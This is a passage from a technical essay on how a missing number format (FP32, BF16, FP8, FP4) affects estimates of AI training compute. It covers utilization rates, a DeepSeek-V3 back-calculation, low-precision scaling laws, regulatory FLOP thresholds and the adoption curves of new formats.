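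In the A100 figures from the PyTorch set and NVIDIA's TensorFlow results, by contrast, mixed precision is about 2.6 times as fast as TF32, although its peak is only twice as high. In a third NVIDIA set, it is 3.2 times as fast, at 3,411 images per second against 1,056. Halving the size of the numbers can at most double the speed of memory and of the tensor cores, so the format alone can't explain these speedups. The runs probably also differed in software, for example in how well NVIDIA had tuned the routines for each format.

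For one transformer, the speedup from TF32 to BF16 was closer to the ratio of the two formats' peaks. In *To FP8 and Back Again*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on servers with eight A100s. A run of 30,000 steps took about four hours in BF16 and eight in TF32. If they used their software's standard batch of about half a million tokens, the 124-million-parameter model reached roughly 95 TFLOP/s per GPU in BF16 and 48 in TF32, each about 30% of the peak.

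Kang, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Training Time Prediction for Mixed Precision-based Distributed Training*, timed single training steps of Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100s in FP32, FP16 and mixed precision, splitting the work between the chips in several ways. Step times varied by a factor of about 2.4 depending on the format. The H100's peak is 15 times higher in 16 bits than in plain FP32, but the paper doesn't specify whether the FP32 runs used plain FP32 or TF32.

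Kang and colleagues tested two existing programs that predict training time, NeuSight and vTrain, in versions built for FP32. On runs in other formats, the average error reached 131% for NeuSight and 148% for vTrain. If the predictions were too long, as they presumably were, an error of 148% means the predicted time was about two and a half times the actual time. Their program checks which format the software assigns to each operation, times the operation in that format, and adds the time spent on communication. Its average error was 9.8% in mixed precision and 10.6% in FP16. The test covered one model on one server, and the method needs the code and the chips, which someone estimating an old model's training compute from its paper doesn't have.

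In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated how long academics would need to train well-known models on one to eight GPUs. For each combination of model and GPUs, they found the largest batch that fits in memory, timed three forward and backward passes and three weight updates, and extrapolated to the full training schedule. They first used default settings, then switched on faster software routines and tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods.

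With default settings, training the language model Pythia-1B would take 41 days on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues count 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for this model, which implies 134 TFLOP/s per chip, or 43% of the BF16 peak. The smaller Pythia-410M reached only 13% of the peak. It needs less than half the operations, but training it on a single A100 would take 232 days, compared with 160 for Pythia-1B. One probable reason is that Pythia-410M has 384 attention heads across its layers while Pythia-1B has 128, and the default software writes a large matrix to memory for every head. For the Pythia models as a group, dividing the operation count by peak speed gave training times about six times too short.

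Switching to a faster chip lowered utilization, much as switching to a faster format would. Pythia-1B took 160 days to train on one A100 and 90 days on one H100 with default settings. The H100's BF16 peak is 3.2 times as high, but the run was only 1.8 times as fast, so utilization dropped from 44% to 25%.

The optimized training times that Khandelwal and colleagues report look too short. Their 18 days for Pythia-1B on four A100s would mean running at 98% of the peak. Even a program that only multiplies matrices reaches just 795 or so of the H100's 989 TFLOP/s, about 80%, according to a measurement quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Khandelwal and colleagues timed three passes on random data, which may have missed some of the work. They also list 8.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Mamba, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters that isn't a transformer, while 6 × parameters × tokens gives 5.0 × 10²¹.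 A utilization based on the first number would be nearly six times too low.

### DeepSeek-V3, worked backwards

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of FP8, because its developer published enough to calculate the speed in two ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model, a mixture of experts, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million hours on NVIDIA's H800. (The widely quoted total of 2.788 million hours includes later training stages.) The count is then

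6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and dividing by 2.664 million × 3,600 seconds gives 343 TFLOP/s per chip.

The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA altered to comply with export rules. It has slower links between chips and lower speed in 64-bit arithmetic, but the same peaks in the formats used for training. Measured against those peaks, DeepSeek-V3's training run reached 35% of the 989 TFLOP/s available in BF16, or 17% of the 1,979 TFLOP/s available in FP8.

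Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek measured the speed directly. Their 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, and each token took about 250 billion operations, including attention. That is 385 TFLOP/s per chip, 12% more than the back-calculation, which used 6 × 37 billion operations per token and left out attention. At this rate the 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the figure in the technical report. Including attention, the total comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

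DeepSeek's stated MFU of 38.9% uses the BF16 peak, although most of the matrix multiplications ran in FP8. Against the FP8 peak it would be 19.5%. Several things held the run back:

- Attention, the output layer and a few other components stayed in BF16 or FP32. If attention accounts for 28 of the 250 billion operations and runs at the BF16 peak, the highest possible speed drops from 1,979 to about 1,780 TFLOP/s.
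- FP8 needs scaling factors for small blocks of numbers. The tensor cores have to pass partial results to the ordinary cores, which apply the factors, and Zhao and colleagues describe the overhead as large.
- Sending tokens to experts on other chips takes about as long as the calculations themselves. DeepSeek overlapped the two, but had to reserve up to 20 of each chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors for communication.
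- Chips stood idle for 2.06 of the 19.93 seconds in each training step, waiting for others to pass on their results.

Now suppose an estimator has only the 2.664 million chip-hours and assumes a utilization of 40%:

| Peak used | TFLOP/s | Estimate in FLOP | Relative to 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 0.07 |
| TF32 | 495 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.51 |
| BF16 | 989 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.03 |
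| FP8 | 1,979 | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.05 |

For DeepSeek-V3, assuming 40% utilization of the FP8 peak gives an estimate twice too high, even though the run did use FP8, while applying the same 40% to the BF16 peak is almost exactly right. The 40% figure comes from runs in 16-bit formats, and an FP8 run doesn't sustain it. For an FP8 run, an estimator should therefore either halve the utilization or keep the BF16 peak. This advice rests on a single case, with unusually heavy communication on chips with slowed-down links, and a simpler model might make better use of FP8.

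### The customary rates

In 2018, OpenAI assumed that training runs reached 33% of peak, and it used FP32 peaks in its calculations for AlexNet and Xception. Epoch AI's 2022 guide suggested 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs.

The evidence behind the 2022 figures comes from runs in different number formats. For language models, it is mainly from 16-bit runs. A team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft had reached 43–52% of peak, and Google had reported 56.5% for its model LaMDA. For image networks, Epoch cited its own experiments, in which single GPUs reached 30–75%. Marius Hobbhahn ran these experiments on a P100 with 13 networks and warned that the software he used to count operations was unreliable.

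The number format in those experiments is also in doubt. Hobbhahn counted a multiply-add as one operation, while NVIDIA's peak counts it as two. He argued that the error cancels out because PyTorch automatically switches to half precision, which doubles the peak, but PyTorch does so only if the training code enables it. If the networks ran in FP32, the correct rates would be twice as high, between 60% and 150%, and rates above 100% are impossible. The experiments therefore only weakly support any particular rate in FP32.

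More recent measurements all use the BF16 peak, and they spread well beyond 30–50%:

| Run | Chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Korthikanti and colleagues, 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters | A100 | 42–56% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 39% |
| *Mecellem Models*, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | H100 | 19–21% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, pre-training | B300 | 18% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, later stage with long texts | B300 | 14% |

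*Mecellem Models* (2026) describes how two small language models were trained further on Turkish legal texts. An estimator might well have only GPU-hours for a project like this, and assuming 40% utilization would double the estimate. A model's size is a poor guide to whether the assumed utilization is too high or too low. According to Epoch's guide, bigger models should have lower utilization because they have to move more data between chips, but Korthikanti and colleagues found that utilization rose from 41.5% at 22 billion parameters to 56.3% at a trillion. Larger models have larger matrices, which keep the tensor cores busier.

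The ResNet-50 runs are almost the only evidence for FP32 utilization on chips with tensor cores, and they suggest a rate above the customary range. The assumed rate greatly affects the estimate for Image GPT, a 2020 model for which OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days and no number format. Epoch's worked example assumes FP16 on tensor cores at 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The FP32 peak at the same 30% would give 1.0 × 10²¹, eight times less. With the utilizations from the ResNet-50 runs, 20% for mixed precision and 54% for FP32, the estimates would be 5.4 × 10²¹ and 1.8 × 10²¹, a factor of three apart.

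## Whether operations in different number formats count the same

DeepSeek-V3's training run performed about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, most of them in FP8. Estimating that total from chip-hours requires knowing the number format. Whether an FP8 multiplication should count as much as a BF16 one is a separate question of convention, which no further detail about the hardware can settle. The two questions are easy to confuse because either can lead an estimator to halve a figure. Halving the assumed utilization of an FP8 run corrects the estimated number of operations, whereas halving the operations because they are only 8 bits wide changes the unit being counted.

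### Counting every operation alike

OpenAI counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation regardless of precision, and noted that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Epoch AI follows the same convention. It acknowledges in its documentation that operations may be more valuable in some formats than in others, but it applies no multiplier. For older models that calculated with integers, it records the number of integer operations.

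The convention of counting all operations equally, whatever their number format, lets estimators compare models from different years without knowing which formats were used. If they weighted operations by format, they would need to know the format for every model in a database.

OpenAI measured compute per model because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Using this measure across number formats assumes that the same number of operations produces about equally good models in each format.

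Operations in 32-bit and 16-bit formats count about the same. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained 465 language models in formats from 3 to 16 bits. They used BF16 models as a stand-in for unlimited precision and found no real difference when they used FP32 models instead. For an old model that might have used either FP32 or FP16, the format therefore affects the estimated number of operations but hardly affects how much each operation contributed to the model's performance.

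### How much learning a low-bit operation buys

Below 16 bits, the evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and its training data. The usual form is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became.

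Kumar and colleagues treat low precision as a loss of parameters. They replace N with

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

where the three P's are the bit lengths of the weights, of the values that pass between layers, and of the keys and values in attention. Each γ describes how sensitive that part is to rounding. With their fitted constants, which include an offset in each exponent, 16 bits throughout leaves 99% of the parameters effective. Eight bits leaves 0.93 × 0.89 × 1.00 = 83%, and 4 bits about a fifth.

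These figures are probably too pessimistic for FP8. Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to models that rounded to integers, and only in the forward pass. When they trained in floating-point formats, losses were slightly lower than predicted. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports significant deviations from their law in low-bit floating-point training. Results also depend on the rounding method. Kumar and colleagues put the best trade-off between precision and compute at 7 to 8 bits, while *QuEST* (2025), which uses a more careful method, puts it at about 4.

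Kim, Saha and colleagues tested formats that recent chips support in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026). Their 375 runs covered models of 280 to 910 million parameters in BF16, MXFP8 and NVFP4, with every combination of formats in the forward and backward passes. MXFP8 is a version of FP8 in which each small block of numbers shares a scaling factor. A 430-million-parameter model trained on 12.8 billion tokens reached a loss of 3.245 in BF16. With NVFP4 in both passes, the loss was 1.1% to 1.7% higher, depending on the rounding method, and most of the increase came from the forward pass.

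Kim and colleagues fit a longer formula:

loss = (A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

ρ_N and ρ_D shrink the effective parameters and the effective data. The two ε's are errors from the forward and backward passes that persist however large the model and the data become. One cause is a weight that keeps jumping back and forth across a rounding boundary. For MXFP8, the fit used to predict larger models gives ρ_N = 0.987, ρ_D = 0.998 and a combined ε of 0.0025. For NVFP4 with the best rounding method, ρ_N is 0.922 and the combined ε is 0.0227.

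These constants can be used to compare operations in different formats. For the 430-million-parameter model, the formula predicts a loss of 3.250 in MXFP8. A BF16 run could reach that loss with about 3% fewer operations if the model and the data shrank in the same proportion. By this calculation, an FP8 operation in this run was worth about 97% of a BF16 operation, and an NVFP4 operation was worth 82%.

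The discount grows with scale, because the persistent errors stay the same while the rest of the avoidable loss shrinks. For a model with 29 billion parameters trained on 580 billion tokens, or about 10²³ FLOP, the formula makes an FP8 operation worth 89% of a BF16 operation and an NVFP4 operation worth only about 40%. The loss in NVFP4 would be less than 1% higher than in BF16, but at that size even a small improvement in loss takes a great deal of compute. This extrapolates to a run about 600 times larger than any Kim and colleagues trained, so the 40% only suggests that the discount could be large. Counting operations the same looks safe for 16-bit formats, reasonable for FP8 and doubtful for FP4.

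A table of weights for operations in different formats would be hard to draw up. The value of an NVFP4 operation depends on the size of the run and on the rounding method, and papers are even less likely to report the rounding method than the format. Other differences between operations can matter far more than format. An essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter gives the example of reasoning training, which teaches a finished language model to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, probably with less than 10% more training compute. (Epoch's best guess is that o1-high was built on GPT-4o, and o1-high also uses more compute on each answer.) Epoch AI nevertheless adds up the two kinds of training without weights. It would be odd to correct for a difference of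 a few percent between formats but not for this larger one.

### Weighting by bit length

US export controls on AI chips do weight operations by format. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in October 2023 rates a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bit length

The rating is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in the format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The A100's 312 TFLOP/s in FP16 give 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the rule's main threshold of 4,800. Its 624 trillion operations per second in INT8 give 624 × 8 = 4,992, and INT4 gives the same result. Regulators might like this measure because a manufacturer can't lower the rating by quoting a different low-bit format.

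The agreement doesn't hold on every chip. Rubin's 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 give 64,000, while its 17,500 in FP8 give 140,000.

Total processing performance rates a chip's speed, but the same weighting can apply to a training run. Kumar and colleagues define the cost of training as

cost = (6/16) × N × D × P

where P is the bit length. At 16 bits this is the familiar 6 × N × D, and at 8 bits it is half as much. They justify the formula by assuming that halving the bits doubles the speed, and concede that the real gain is usually smaller. Kim and colleagues use the measured speed-up instead. They divide the operations of each pass by its speed-up over BF16, for which they assume 1.8 in MXFP8, and call the result BF16-equivalent FLOP.

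Both formulas measure how much chip capacity a run took up, which is useful for planning a budget. The right weight for each number format then depends on the chip. Judged by peak speeds, an FP8 operation takes up half as much capacity as a BF16 operation on an H100, but less than a quarter as much on Rubin.

Weighting operations by bit length would also change which estimates are affected by a missing number format. On the H100, peak throughput times bit length is practically equal for BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8), so an estimator with only chip-hours would get the same weighted total for either format, provided utilization was the same. On the A100, not knowing whether a model used FP32 or a 16-bit format would still leave an eightfold uncertainty. Weighting would be a poor trade, because most good estimates come from counting operations, which would then require knowing the format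 for every model.

Training the 430-million-parameter model takes 6 × 4.3 × 10⁸ × 12.8 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in either format.

| Measure | Run in BF16 | Run in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, all counted alike | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Operations weighted by bit length | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| BF16 operations that take the same chip-time, at a speed-up of 1.8 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
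| BF16 operations that reach the same loss, by the law of Kumar and colleagues (8-bit integers) | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| BF16 operations that reach the same loss, by the law of Kim and colleagues | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Weighting operations by bit length would record a model trained in FP8 as having used half the compute of the same model trained in BF16, although the two would perform almost equally well. The unweighted count is therefore better for studying how performance grows with compute. A database can list the number format next to the count so that anyone interested in cost can apply a weight later.

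### Taking the fastest format a system supports

Another way to deal with an unknown format is to use the highest speed in any format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to select systems for its dataset, which covers about 500 computer systems from 2019 to 2025. A system qualifies if its highest speed across 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats is at least 1% of that of the leading system of its time.

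Pilz and colleagues base their main trends on 16-bit performance rather than best speed. Few developers trained in 8 bits in the early 2020s, so best speed would make systems from that time with 8-bit support look more powerful than they were in practice. They are unsure when 8-bit training stopped being rare. The choice made almost no difference to the growth in total speed among leading systems, which was 2.54-fold a year in 16 bits and 2.55-fold by best speed. It made more difference for individual chips (1.60-fold in 16 bits and 1.77-fold by best speed) and for the total speed of leading privately owned systems (2.69-fold and 3.00-fold).

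A chip's speed in its fastest number format is suitable for measuring what a system could do. Using that speed to estimate the compute of a training run assumes that the developer used that format. The A100 is fastest in INT8, so this method would double the estimate for an ordinary BF16 run. For an FP32 run on a V100, the estimate would be eight times too high at the same utilization. The result is better treated as an upper limit.

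### What the law counts

The EU AI Act counts operations in all floating-point formats the same. It defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ of them, so an FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP32 one. Read literally, the definition excludes integer arithmetic. That could matter because, as Epoch AI notes, the EU includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and a developer might generate such data with a model that runs in INT8.

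California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The definition does not weight operations by format or allow a margin of error. It may change, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the definitions are to be updated annually.

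Counting operations the same in every number format also makes the thresholds harder to avoid. If the EU weighted operations by bit length, a developer could switch a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations from BF16 to FP8 and report 7.5 × 10²⁴, below the 10²⁵ threshold, for nearly the same model.

According to WilmerHale, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines let providers estimate their compute from hardware use or from the architecture, provided the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that used the H100's FP8 peak for a BF16 run, with utilization measured against the BF16 peak, would overestimate compute by a factor of two, which is outside that margin. Providers can look up the format in their own records, but outside estimators often can't. OpenAI aimed only for its estimates to be correct within a factor of two to three.

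## Inferring the number format from the year

A paper's date is the easiest clue to an unstated number format. Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming FP32 for work before 2019, because developers rarely trained in FP16 until then, and considering 16-bit formats for later work. Apart from a remark about software defaults, it doesn't give a year from which 16 bits should be the first guess. The rule assumes that developers gain no speed from a format until chips support it, and that they then adopt it after a fairly regular delay.

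### When each format became usable

According to the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, chips began to support FP16 in 2017 with the V100's tensor cores, BF16 in 2018 with Google's TPUs, and then TF32, FP8 and 4-bit formats with successive NVIDIA generations. The BF16 date is slightly late, since the TPU v2 of 2017 already multiplied in BF16.

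| Format | First chips to run it fast | What training needed besides the chip |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | P100 (2016), V100 (2017) | Loss scaling and FP32 master weights (2017) |
| BF16 | TPU v2 (2017), A100 (2020) | FP32 master weights |
| TF32 | A100 (2020) | Nothing |
| FP8 | H100 (2022) | Scaling factors for each matrix or block (2022–2024) |
| FP4 | B200 (2024) | A more elaborate recipe (2025) |

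The first premise holds for speed but not for storage. Some of the earliest FP16 experiments ran on NVIDIA's Maxwell GPUs, which had no tensor cores. The researchers stored numbers in FP16 but did the arithmetic in a higher precision, so the right peak for such a run is the FP32 one. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes a similar approach for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, which has no FP4 tensor cores. The method compresses stored values and the traffic between chips to FP4 but does the heavy multiplications in FP8, so the right peak is the FP8 one, despite "FP4 Training" in the title.

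The delay in the second premise comes partly from the time developers need to replace their chips. In the supercomputer dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the V100 made up more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100, which came out in 2020, was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of the total by July 2024. The dataset covers few TPUs, so these shares apply mostly outside Google.

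### How loss scaling made FP16 usable

*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos et al., 2017; usually cited as Micikevicius et al.) showed how to train in FP16 without losing accuracy. According to the paper, training systems at the time used FP32, which supports the year rule for 2017 and earlier. Researchers had already tried even smaller formats, but they usually kept the gradients in FP32, and their large image classifiers lost accuracy.

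In Multibox SSD, a network that finds objects in pictures, many gradients were smaller than 2⁻²⁴, the smallest positive FP16 value, while much of the upper part of FP16's range stayed empty. Loss scaling moves the gradients up into the empty part. One training step goes as follows:

1. The software copies the FP32 master weights into FP16.
2. It runs the forward pass in FP16 and calculates the loss, the number that measures the model's error.
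3. It multiplies the loss by a constant, the scaling factor.
4. It runs the backward pass in FP16. Each gradient is a product of factors that begins with the loss, so every gradient comes out larger by the same constant.
5. It checks the gradients for infinities and invalid values. If it finds any, it skips the rest of the step.
6. It divides the gradients by the constant and uses them to update the FP32 master weights.

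A gradient of 2⁻²⁶ (about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸) rounds to zero in FP16. A scaling factor of 8 (2³) raises it to 2⁻²³, which FP16 can hold. Dividing by 8 in FP32 then restores the original value, so the weight receives the correct update. The detector Multibox SSD failed to train in FP16 without scaling, but with a factor of 8 it scored 77.1%, against 76.9% in FP32. bigLSTM, a large language model of the time, needed a factor of 128, and without scaling its training diverged after 300,000 steps.

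Narang and colleagues used constant factors between 8 and about 32,000. A larger factor is harmless unless it pushes a gradient past the largest FP16 value, which turns the gradient into an infinity that would permanently ruin the weights. Later software adjusts the factor automatically. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), PyTorch raises it when steps finish cleanly and lowers it when an infinity appears.

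In 2017 developers had to choose the loss-scaling factor themselves, and Narang and colleagues listed automating this choice as future work. They also noted that speeding up whole networks still depended on better software libraries. We would therefore expect some delay between the V100 and the widespread use of FP16. If a paper mentions loss scaling, its model was almost certainly trained in FP16. A paper that doesn't mention it may also describe a model trained in FP16, since none of the six image classifiers in the 2017 experiments needed loss scaling.

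### Epoch AI's count

The best evidence on the length of the delay is Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Epoch AI started from 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 and looked for each model's training format in its technical report and its code on GitHub.

A script first searched these documents for keywords such as "fp16", "dtype" and "mixed_precision". It kept 3,000 characters on either side of each hit and merged passages that overlapped. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 then read the passages from each source and returned a format with the evidence for it. In a second stage, GPT-4.1 compared the findings from all sources and gave the model being studied one label or none. It gave a technical report more weight than the code when the two disagreed, because developers often change their code after a release.

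The script found a format for 272 of the 837 models (32%). Of these, 112 are open-source. In a wider set of more than 1,500 models, it found a format for 570, and the trends were very similar. Epoch AI treats "FP16" and "FP16 mixed precision" as the same format, which suits the hardware method.

FP16 and BF16 each gained some early users in their first two years, reached about 50% adoption around the third year, and became the default within five years. In May 2025, Epoch AI placed BF16 near the end of this adoption cycle and FP8 at the beginning.

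To check the labels, Epoch AI determined the format by hand for 194 rows and found eight errors, or 4%. Given the sample size, the true error rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. It could be higher among models whose format could be found. If two thirds of the 194 rows had no format to find, as in the full set, then only about 63 had one, and eight errors among those would be 13%. Epoch AI attributes most of the errors to cases where the format had to be inferred from context, and some to GPT-4.1 giving a confident answer based on weak evidence.

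### Rough probabilities by year

Epoch AI's milestones are enough for a rough curve. An S-shaped (logistic) curve that passes through 50% in year three and 85% in year five, taking 85% as the meaning of "default", is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.87 × (t − 3)))

where t is the number of years since the format became available. The V100 came out in 2017, but few developers can have had one before 2018, so the table gives both starting years.

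| Year of publication | Share in 16 bits, counting from 2017 | Counting from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15% | 7% |
| 2019 | 30% | 15% |
| 2020 | 50% | 30% |
| 2021 | 70% | 50% |
| 2022 | 85% | 70% |
| 2023 | 93% | 85% |

The percentages are reconstructed from two milestones, not measured, and the lowest are the least certain. They cover all 16-bit formats together. The distinction between FP16 and BF16 seldom matters for an estimate, because BF16 mostly replaced FP16 rather than FP32, and both have the same tensor core peak on NVIDIA's data-centre chips from the A100 onward.

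On these figures, assuming FP32 for a paper from 2018 is right about nine times in ten. FP32 is still the better guess for 2019. The year gives hardly any guidance for 2020 and 2021, and from 2022 a 16-bit format is the better guess. The year is least informative when many developers were using the V100, whose peak speed is eight times higher in 16-bit than in FP32.

If the paper names the chip, the estimator can improve on the table's estimate. For a K80 or an early TPU, the year is irrelevant because the format doesn't change the peak. For a V100, the table's share needs two adjustments. Leaving out models trained on older GPUs raises it, and leaving out models trained on TPUs lowers it. Suppose that 30 of 100 models published in 2019 used 16 bits, as in the table. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 100 ran on older GPUs where FP16 brought little benefit, and that 15 ran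 on TPUs in BF16. If none of the models on older GPUs used 16 bits, then 15 of the remaining 45 did, or 33%, which is close to the table's 30%.

### How far to trust the curves

Two thirds of the models have no label, and they probably differ from the labelled ones. If about a third of a year's models have labels, and half of those used 16 bits, the share among all that year's models could in principle be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

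For older papers, 16-bit training is probably more common among the labelled models than among all models. A developer who trains in FP16 has to set it up and may well mention it, while one who trains in FP32 has no particular reason to mention the format. Most of Epoch AI's example keywords also point to a deliberate choice. If developers who used 16 bits were twice as likely to mention it as those who used FP32, a labelled share of 50% would correspond to 33% of all models and about 25% of the unlabelled ones. Estimators need a guess only for the unlabelled models, so it would be sensible to use the table's row for the previous year when a paper doesn't indicate its format.

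For recent models the bias probably runs the other way, and a count of the published cases may miss much of the early use of FP8. Developers of very large models, often around or above the 90th percentile of compute for their year, tend to adopt new formats first. These developers have also become the most secretive, and Epoch AI could not determine the format of many well-known recent models.

Some of the labels also rest on the kind of reasoning that the curves might otherwise be used to test. When no document states a format, Epoch AI's script infers one from default settings or certain software. The people who checked the labels sometimes had to consider which hardware was available at the time and which format the software used by default. Where labels were inferred this way, their agreement with the year rule is not evidence for the rule. The hand check also used the same kinds of documents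 as the script, so it tested whether GPT-4.1 had read them correctly, not whether they describe the actual training run. If a developer updated the code after release, for example, an old model could appear to have used a newer format. A more independent test would use only models whose papers state the format outright. Epoch AI's script distinguishes these from inferred cases, but the published curves combine them.

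Publication also lags behind training. Epoch AI's database records the date on which a model was published, announced or released, and enters 1 July if only the year is known. Its example entry, Meta's Llama 2 70B, is dated 18 July 2023 and lists 1,728 hours (72 days) of training. Training therefore began no later than early May, and preparing the release would have taken more time. The table is already based on release dates, so an estimator should use the 2020 row for a model trained in 2019 but released in 2020. The lag does need correcting for when reasoning from hardware, because a paper from early 2018 may describe a run that finished before its authors could get a V100.

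### FP8 and FP4 by late 2026

Epoch AI says FP8 could become the standard around 2028 if it follows the pattern of the 16-bit formats. The forecast extrapolates from two earlier cycles, and FP8 had a slower start than either.

The H100 has supported FP8 since late 2022, but the single scaling factor that had been enough for FP16 didn't work for FP8. *the state of fp8 training* (2025), a set of notes on the research, explains that FP8 has enough range for any one matrix of activations or gradients but not for all of them at once, so the software has to keep a separate factor for each matrix. NVIDIA's library for the H100 calculates each factor from the largest values in previous steps, which avoids an extra pass through the data. In long runs, unusually large values in one type of layer could also derail training at around 200 billion tokens, even if it had looked stable until then. One group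 of researchers then changed that layer and trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 solved the problem differently, with separate factors for small blocks of each matrix, and at the end of 2024 it became the first very large model with a well-documented FP8 run.

The developers' own reports now cover several large runs below 16 bits. The last column is 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Model | Report | Main format in pre-training | FLOP |
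|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | FP8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | Probably FP8 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | NVFP4 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | NVFP4 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

The entry for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the optimizer, batch size and learning rate of the pre-training run, but no number format alongside them. It mentions an "existing FP8 training framework" when describing how DeepSeek introduced FP4 after pre-training, for the expert weights and part of the attention calculation. The estimator should use the FP8 peak even for the training that used FP4, because current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 numbers no faster than FP8 by FP8.

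FP8 is no longer limited to large developers. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model that a low-budget lab trained in FP8 from the first step, on RTX 5090 consumer cards. In tests at five model sizes, the loss was only 0.003 to 0.004 higher than with BF16. About 72% of the computation ran in FP8. If FP8 is twice as fast as BF16, that mixture can run at most 1.56 times as fast as BF16 alone, so the full FP8 peak would be too high even for a run reported as FP8.

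NVIDIA went straight from BF16 to FP4 within one family of models. It trained Nemotron 3 Nano in BF16, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that it trained the next model in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. The method, from *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), uses scaling factors for blocks of 16 numbers. It also rounds gradients up or down at random, so that rounding errors cancel out on average, and mixes the values in some matrices beforehand to spread out extreme ones.

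*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes its 20-trillion-token run as the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training its developers know of. To measure the loss of accuracy, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses with those of the NVFP4 run. The gap averaged less than 0.4%. This is weaker evidence than a full BF16 run would provide, because all three copies had been trained in FP4 before the switch. Public evidence from outside NVIDIA is much smaller in scale. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) covers models of up to 3 billion parameters and 64 billion tokens, and makes no claim about larger ones.

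Both Nemotron runs kept some layers in larger formats, including the last 15% of the network and the layers that feed attention. If that last 15% takes 15% of the operations and runs at the BF16 peak, the highest possible speed on a B200 falls from 9,000 to about 6,200 TFLOP/s. Guessing the training format from the published weights can also give the wrong answer, as it would for Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose base version NVIDIA released in BF16.

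Whether FP8 is on schedule for 2028 depends on when its cycle began. If it began with the H100 in 2022, FP8 should have reached 50% in 2025 and about 70% in 2026. That seems too high for models in general. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on NVIDIA's widely used training software, still describes BF16 as "standard practice" and FP8 and FP4 as a more aggressive step. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* calls low precision "a standard technique" for training language models, but this may be true of the largest models and not of most. If the cycle began with DeepSeek-V3, FP8 would reach 50% around the end of 2027 and become the default around the end of 2029. Epoch AI's date lies between the two schedules.

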